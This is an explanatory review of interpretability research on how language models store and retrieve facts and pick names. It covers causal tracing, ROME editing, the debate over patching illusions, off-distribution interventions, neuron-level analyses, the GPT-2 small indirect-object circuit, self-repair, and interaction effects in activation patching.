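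They also restored the outputs of the MLP layers and the attention layers separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored clean states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers mostly still did. Information about the Eiffel Tower restored in the lowest layers therefore had little effect unless the middle MLP layers could process it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not cause a similar loss.

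From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers receive a vector that represents the subject and add facts about it, such as its location. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

The measurements show directly that the answer is sensitive to these states. They are consistent with the proposed lookup, but the effects are averaged across facts. Although the average peaks in layer 15, the effect for an individual fact may peak in a different layer.

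### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues tested the mechanism by trying to change a fact. An MLP layer expands its input with one matrix and shrinks it again with another, called the down-projection. They treated the down-projection, *W*, as a memory that returns a value *v* when it receives a key *k*, so that *v* = *Wk*. If the key stands for the Eiffel Tower, the value should include its being in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces the value:

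1. Find the key, *k*\*. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end with "Eiffel Tower", and average the activations that enter *W* at the last token.
2. Find the new value, *v*\*. Search for an output of the layer that makes the model predict "Rome" but barely changes how it continues "Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

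*C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ times (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix and *k*\* has length 1, the output for a key at right angles to *k*\* does not change, and the output for a key whose dot product with *k*\* is one half changes by half as much as the output for *k*\*.

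They tested ROME on false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A good edit should hold when someone rephrases the prompt, and it should leave similar subjects alone. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome shouldn't move the Louvre. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rephrasing | True answer preferred for similar subjects |
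|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary retraining of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Retraining with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. The edited model wrote that Curie had collaborated with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change what it names as Seattle's iconic landmark.

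Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects had peaked. They took this as confirmation that the model stores the facts there.

### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

That agreement is between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether it also holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, then a fact that traces to layer 17 should be easier to edit in layer 17 than a fact that traces to layer 5.

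They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. Many of the facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, although ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit somewhere in layers 4–9. For each fact, they ran ROME at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

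A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the new answer. They then used regressions to predict the score from the layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Layer and tracing effect | 0.948 |

If you already know which layer ROME will edit, the tracing result adds almost nothing to your prediction of how well the edit will work. In most layers, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was close to zero. In layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, it was −0.13, meaning that facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

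The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks because the average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer except the last. Much of the variation probably comes from edits that failed in the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the layer accounted for only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Scores for rephrased prompts and similar subjects led to the same conclusion.

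Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit must make the model answer "Paris" even though the Eiffel Tower's name is blurred. It added 3 points there, which is statistically significant but too little to help anyone choose a layer.

### What localisation is for

Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact during normal processing, whereas editing experiments measure where a change will alter the answer. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in layer 6 may override what layers 16–20 contribute.

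A successful edit at the layer that tracing picks out is evidence that the fact is stored there only if edits at other layers fail, because an edit could also succeed at a layer the fact only passes through. In GPT-J, edits at other layers mostly succeed.

Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. This would partly explain the result, since it implies that many layers are suitable for an edit, but it doesn't explain why edits also work well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing did help draw attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. They add that this claim also needs to be tested on individual facts.

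Anyone who only wants to correct a fact can skip the tracing and try editing each layer. Partly because of the finding by Hase and colleagues, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to three kinds of matrix across the layers of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Why an edit can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact became clearer from work on a finer kind of patching. To isolate one piece of information, such as the city, researchers often patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone:

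patched activation = original activation + (*p*′ − *p*)**v**

Here **v** is a unit vector, *p* is the component of the original activation along **v**, and *p*′ is the component of the other input's activation along **v**.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a very small network how such a patch can mislead. The network takes a number *x* and computes three hidden values, then an output:

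h₁ = *x*, h₂ = 0, h₃ = *x*

*y* = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = *x*

The network simply copies its input through h₃. The value h₁ also holds the input but is disconnected from the output. The value h₂ is dormant: it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5:

| Patch along | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
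|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, **v** is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two activations have components 5/√2 and 1/√2 along it, so the patch adds 4/√2 times **v**, which is (2, 2, 0). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as when h₃ is patched. The patch changes the output because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ affects the output, although patching either alone has no effect. In normal use, no information about the input passes through h₂, but a researcher who saw only the output would conclude that **v** carries the input.

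Real transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each down-projection turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8 while the model chose between two names at the end of a sentence. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the predicted effect, and still found a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names.

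Each patch's effect was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name, and a larger reduction means that it prefers the wrong one.

| Patch | Reduction in MLP 8 | Reduction in the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
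| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. A direction with an even stronger effect could still be found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. An effect of this size is therefore not evidence that the original layer had learned to represent the order of the names.

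#### The connection to fact editing

Makelov and colleagues then trained directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation.

ROME is mathematically close to such a patch. It adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how far an activation extends along one direction. Each ROME edit was compared with an intervention along a single direction, chosen to have nearly the same effect, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part, the interventions' rewrite scores all fell below 0.001.

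An edit can therefore work by taking a signal that identifies the Eiffel Tower, which the layer normally doesn't use, and connecting it to the output. Any MLP layer that receives information about the subject is likely to have such a signal, whether or not it stores the subject's location. This is a good explanation of why ROME works in so many layers. It undermines the inference that the edited layer held the original fact, but it isn't a criticism of ROME as an editor, since an edit is meant to change the network.

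### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They don't dispute the main measurements. In their own rerun of the name task, patching the trained direction produced the predicted name 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP, the same contrast Makelov and colleagues found.

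They first object that the test of removing a direction's disconnected part can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the small network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with only the connected part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires. In this example, rescaling raises the output for h₃ to 5, so h₃ passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse. But the misleading direction, which combines h₁ and h₂, now passes too. The network has only one output, so it has only one connected direction, and patching along that direction always transfers the whole answer. Without rescaling, the misleading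 direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 from h₃. Neither version of the test can therefore separate the good direction from the misleading one in this small network.

Wu and colleagues' general point still holds. Natural inputs also cause variation in disconnected directions, so a direction that the model uses may have a large disconnected part. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, because the down-projection has up to 768 connected dimensions instead of one. The whole-layer patch and the random weights also support the case against MLP 8.

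A more radical alternative is that MLP 8 contains two signals about the order of the names that cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because their argument implies that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

#### How much the patch has to change

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the effect in MLP 8 is large enough to need explaining. The intervention there reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, the logit difference halves but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably shifts the logit difference by half matters even if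 it can't change the answer alone, because three such components together could.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model answer "Rome", which would reveal little about how the model recalls locations. The objection doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentences.

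Wu and colleagues want researchers to train a direction on many examples and show that it produces the predicted answers on new ones. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for the direction in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information past the patch at that position. They also recommend then checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

It makes sense to ask for both. In the small network, patching h₁ and h₂ together gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so even a perfect score on new examples wouldn't reveal the problem. You can detect it because h₂ has the value 2, which no input produces.

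### States that the network never reaches by itself

An off-distribution state can be harmless. Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which is also off-distribution because h₁ and h₃ are equal for every real input, but the output is unaffected by this mismatch because h₁ has no influence on it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often interventions create off-distribution states and when they matter.

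They prove with a circle that ordinary patching can create them. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and natural inputs produce every point within a distance *r* of the centre. One input gives (*r*, 0) and another gives (0, *r*). A patch that takes the first number from one and the second number from the other produces (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2 ≈ 1.41*r*

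Both original points are inside the circle, but the mixture is well outside it. With nearly any shape, some mixtures will fall outside if a researcher patches enough pairs. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of permitted values is also permitted.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations in terms of a few features), and distributed alignment search. Causal tracing raises the same concern, because no text produces the noisy vectors of the corrupted run, and the restored run combines them with a clean state.

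#### Harmless and harmful cases

A divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the computation the researcher is describing. The clearest example is a change in a disconnected direction. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, however. For example, the patched value of h₁ doesn't affect the claim that h₃ determines the output, but it would matter to someone studying h₁.

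To illustrate a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a network with three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than 0. Natural examples of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and natural examples of class B activate none. To make the network classify B examples as A, they added the average difference between the two classes. This worked on both of their class B examples, but while it activated unit 1 in one of them, as a natural example might, it activated only unit 3 in the other, which no natural input does.

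One of the two successes came from a pathway that the network never uses. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would count both, and might conclude that the network uses the added difference to tell the classes apart.

An unnatural state can also have effects that the experiment misses. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. With unit 3 active, the network still output A when the signal was weak, but it switched to C once the signal rose above 0.75. Without the intervention, a signal below 1 wouldn't produce C. An experiment that used only weak signals would have missed the switch to C.

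#### Keeping patches close to natural states

Their proposed remedy applies to methods that train a direction. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the value *u* and another has the value *w*. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs that really have these values, averages them, and adds a penalty to the training for patched states that differ from the average:

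penalty = ½ × squared distance from the average − ½ × cosine similarity to the average

Cosine similarity is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving the penalty a small weight brought the patched states closer to natural ones, and the patches produced the predicted answers as often as before. In a much simpler artificial task, a version of the penalty that covered only the relevant directions reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of their training.

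Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it. They have no general way to tell harmful divergences from harmless ones, and the penalty applies equally to both. The researcher must also know which natural inputs have which values, and this depends on the hypothesis being tested.

Their own three-unit network shows another weakness. The average of its two natural class A examples activates none of the units, so the network would not assign that average to class A. A patched state can therefore match the average exactly and still fail to behave like either example. They recommend reporting the size of the divergence as well as reducing it, and repeating each intervention in varied contexts, which would catch some of the cases that the penalty misses.

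### How many neurons hold a fact

None of these methods shows whether a fact depends on a handful of neurons within a layer or on hundreds. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what individual neurons contribute to a model's output, partly by switching neurons off. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. They also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

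This is compatible with the view of Meng and colleagues, who regarded a whole matrix as the memory, not a single neuron. But it suggests that there may be no short description of where a fact is stored. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the John credited with the fourth Gospel. Switching that neuron off could disturb either fact, even though neither is stored there. Removing neurons one at a time can also miss redundant ones, as it does with attention heads.

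Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also treat neurons as readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. They measured sparsity in one model, so inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed more neurons to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, but those neurons were a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. These counts cover predictions in general, not facts in particular, but they suggest that finding every neuron behind an answer will take more work in larger models.

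Missing some of the places where a model stores a fact matters most when a developer wants the model to lose dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Wrong answers on a test are therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A better check is to try to recover it, for instance by rewording the questions or briefly retraining the model on related material.

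## Tracing how GPT-2 small picks the right name

A model that keeps its knowledge after training meant to remove it may have more than one way to produce the answer. Researchers have studied this kind of redundancy most closely in a much simpler task, where GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction in MLP 8 on the same task.

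In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour, which they call indirect object identification, to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers have re-examined this circuit more than any other, partly because they use it to check automatic methods of finding circuits. The roles of the main heads have held up well. But later work shows that a head's measured effect depends so much on the state of the other heads that two standard forms of patching can rank the same head 1st and 133rd.

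### What the heads do

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, here the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The circuit does roughly this. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.

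| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Also detect the repetition, using what the Previous Token heads copied |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
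| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Look at the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Look at the same name and lower its score |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name when the Name Movers are missing |

### Path patching

Noising a head shows its total effect, including whatever it does by way of later heads. To find out which heads act directly on which, Wang and colleagues invented path patching. Their corrupted prompts have three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice. To measure how a sender head affects a receiver, such as a later head or the final output, the researcher runs the model four times:

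1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt, holding every other head at its original value. Record what would now reach the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

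Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route that passes through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open and count as direct.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Corrupting the direct path to the output from any of the three Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) lowered the logit difference a lot, while corrupting the path from head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that affect where the Name Movers attend, and found the S-Inhibition heads. After two more rounds, they found the heads that detect the repeated name.

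Path patching shows which heads influence which, but not what they do, so Wang and colleagues tested separately whether the Name Movers copy names. They passed the vectors of names through each head's weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the S-Inhibition heads pass on. These heads' output could steer the Name Movers away from a certain name ("John") or a certain position (where the repeated name first appeared). To change one signal at a time, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. When the name signal came from an unrelated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the position signal pointed to the other name, the difference fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. The S-Inhibition heads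 therefore rely mostly on position. This is good evidence for a mechanism, because the two accounts predict different results for the same intervention.

Wang and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that Mary's name also appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. Still, few accounts of a mechanism have led to a correct prediction about reliability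 on new inputs.

### Faithful, but not complete

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, all of which involved removing heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over the three-name prompts that had the same template. The average kept information about the grammar but not about the names.

The faithfulness test removes every head outside the circuit. This changed the logit difference by 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, which is why papers often say that the circuit explains 87% of the behaviour. However, the paper's figures are not entirely consistent, because its minimality results appear to list the complete circuit at 2.62, which would be 74%. The faithfulness test also leaves all the MLP layers in place, although the model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed.

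A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the Backup and Negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so half the published circuit is unnecessary if faithfulness is the only criterion.

The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. It removes the same set of heads, *K*, from both the circuit and the full model:

incompleteness score = |score of the circuit without *K* − score of the model without *K*|

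If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the score should be small for every *K*. It was small for random sets and for whole groups, such as all the Name Movers. But when Wang and colleagues searched for high-scoring sets by adding one head at a time, they found scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not interpret. The published circuit therefore describes the intact model well but can be badly wrong about a damaged one.

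The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit contributes. For each head, the researcher looks for a set of other heads whose removal makes this head matter. All 26 heads passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The test ignores the direction of the change. Removing the third Name Mover, 9.6, after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counted in favour of including it.

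### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now supplying the name, so the small drop doesn't show that the Name Movers hardly matter in the intact model. They chose eight of these other heads as Backup Name Movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble Name Movers in the intact model.

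They guessed that this compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network does better if other parts can take over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

Researchers call the compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two changes:

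self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct contribution to that score

If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models on ordinary text, mostly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

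#### Repair without a spare part

Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and its removal enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

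Another part of the self-repair comes from heads that oppose the answer less. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that when earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, Negative Name Mover 10.7 lowers that word's score. In "All's fair in love and", it lowers "love", which helps the model reach "war". This suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text. In the name task, the word it suppresses is the right answer. If the Name Movers are removed, the answer is predicted less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. The two Negative heads together account for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

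*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair comes from components that already oppose each other in the undamaged model, and that this opposition becomes visible when one side is removed. Seven heads in the name task follow the relationship it predicts, and all seven oppose other components in this way. But opposition can't explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from the larger GPT-2 XL and found that components other than the suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits that the model recovered.

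#### Finding the spares

Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much removing each one mattered. A random backup head outranked a random non-backup head 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Ranking the heads by how much more each one mattered after the Name Movers were removed raised this to 94%. The improvement is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups by their effect after the same removal. Still, it shows that a search that never removes the Name Movers will mostly miss the backups.

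Similar redundancy exists in newer models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested six models on the name task by removing a small part of the activations at the second mention of the repeated name, at the end of the prompt, or at both. In five of the models, removing either part alone left much of the ability intact, while removing both reduced it almost to chance. In GPT-2 small, removing the part at the repeated name alone was enough. How redundant a model looks also depends on how much the researcher removes, since larger removals at one position were enough in some of the other models too.

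### Four runs for one head

Self-repair shows up when researchers remove heads, but the same dependence on other components distorts ordinary patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate a head's own effect from its interaction with the rest of the model. This takes four runs. The logit differences here are invented:

| Run | Prompt | Head's activation | Logit difference |
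|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | original | original | 4 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0 |
| Noising | original | corrupted | 3.5 |
| Denoising | corrupted | original | 3 |

From these they calculate three quantities:

natural indirect effect (NIE) = clean − noising = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5

pure indirect effect (PIE) = denoising − corrupted = 3 − 0 = 3

interaction (INT) = clean − denoising − noising + corrupted = 4 − 3 − 3.5 + 0 = −2.5

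So NIE = PIE + INT. This head can restore three quarters of the behaviour by itself, but corrupting it removes only an eighth, because other components have the same effect when they receive the original prompt.

The interaction can also be positive. If restoring a head in the corrupted run gives 0 and corrupting it in the clean run gives 3, then PIE is 0, NIE is 1 and INT is 1. Such a head does nothing alone but supports others. (The terms vary between papers. In this terminology, the indirect effect that Meng and colleagues measured with causal tracing is a PIE, because they restored clean states.)

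The interaction arises because a patch changes one component, while everything that bypasses it through the residual stream still comes from the other prompt. If later layers simply added the two contributions, INT would be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that three things limit its size: how much the change of prompt alters the head's output, how much it alters everything that bypasses the head, and how far the later layers depart from simple addition.

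#### Two rankings of the same heads

They measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. These are some of the averages, with each head's rank in brackets:

| Head | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, Name Mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| 9.6, Name Mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| 10.10, Backup | 0.481 (4th) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20th) |
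| 5.5, Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| 8.6, S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| 10.7, Negative | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

Noising, the more common method, places head 9.6 near the bottom, as if this Name Mover hurt the model. This fits the head's odd result in the minimality test, where the circuit did better without it.

Denoising has the opposite flaw. It assigns almost no importance to heads that detect the repetition, because a signal to ignore "John" has little effect in a prompt that contains neither John nor Mary. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by PIE would lose eight of the nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the PIE also varied between prompts by more than its average size, so the averages are a poor guide to individual prompts.

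The rank correlation between the two orderings (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the corrupted prompt just swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919. But a prompt with swapped names still repeats a name in the same place, so patching can't detect the heads that track the repetition. With these prompts, noising left all four Induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second.

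Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, whose circuits they already know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such transformers. A method can therefore do well on these transformers and still rank the heads of a trained model badly.

They propose using INT as a clue to what a head does, with a negative value suggesting that the head is a backup. Their follow-up shows that this clue can be weak. A backup for the Name Movers should matter more once they are removed. Three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers have a negative INT, but removing the Name Movers changed each head's effect by less than 0.02. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2, with an INT of almost zero, went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping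 it by 0.24. Researchers still have to remove both heads to find out whether one compensates for the other.

### Removing everything costs less than removing the circuit

Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did this to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing just the 26 caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

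The other 118 heads explain this. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help the model pick the right name. But if the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them raises the difference by about 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. If the clean logit difference here is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, corrupting the circuit alone leaves a difference of about −1.2, which means the model gives "John" the higher logit. Corrupting all the heads leaves a difference near zero.

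A large drop after a knockout can therefore overstate a circuit's contribution, just as a small drop after removing one head can understate it. The 1.44 is also about three times the 0.46 gap in the original faithfulness test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activations from individual corrupted prompts at every position, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages and defined the circuit position by position. The faithfulness score depends on the method of removal, so neither number is the circuit's true faithfulness.

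Small sets of heads can likewise do far more together than their separate scores suggest. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) counted a set of heads as a circuit for this task only if it scored at least 0.9. In GPT-2 small, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but a set of three reached 0.9.

### What patching one head at a time can miss

Someone who has measured a head's effect will usually want to reuse the number. If patching a Name Mover changes the logit difference by 0.5, would it still do so after an earlier head had changed? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why patching one site at a time generally can't answer this. (A site is any component whose output the researcher replaces.)

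Suppose head A feeds head B, and a single number describes the output of each. Both numbers are 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally copies A, so *b* = *a*. Here are two rules for how the model's output might depend on them:

Rule 1: *y* = *a* + *b*

Rule 2: *y* = *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*)

| Intervention | *a* | *b* | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
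| Set B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The extra term in rule 2 is zero whenever B copies A or A keeps its clean value. Every experiment that patches a single head meets one of these conditions, so these experiments can't distinguish the rules, but patching both heads at once does.

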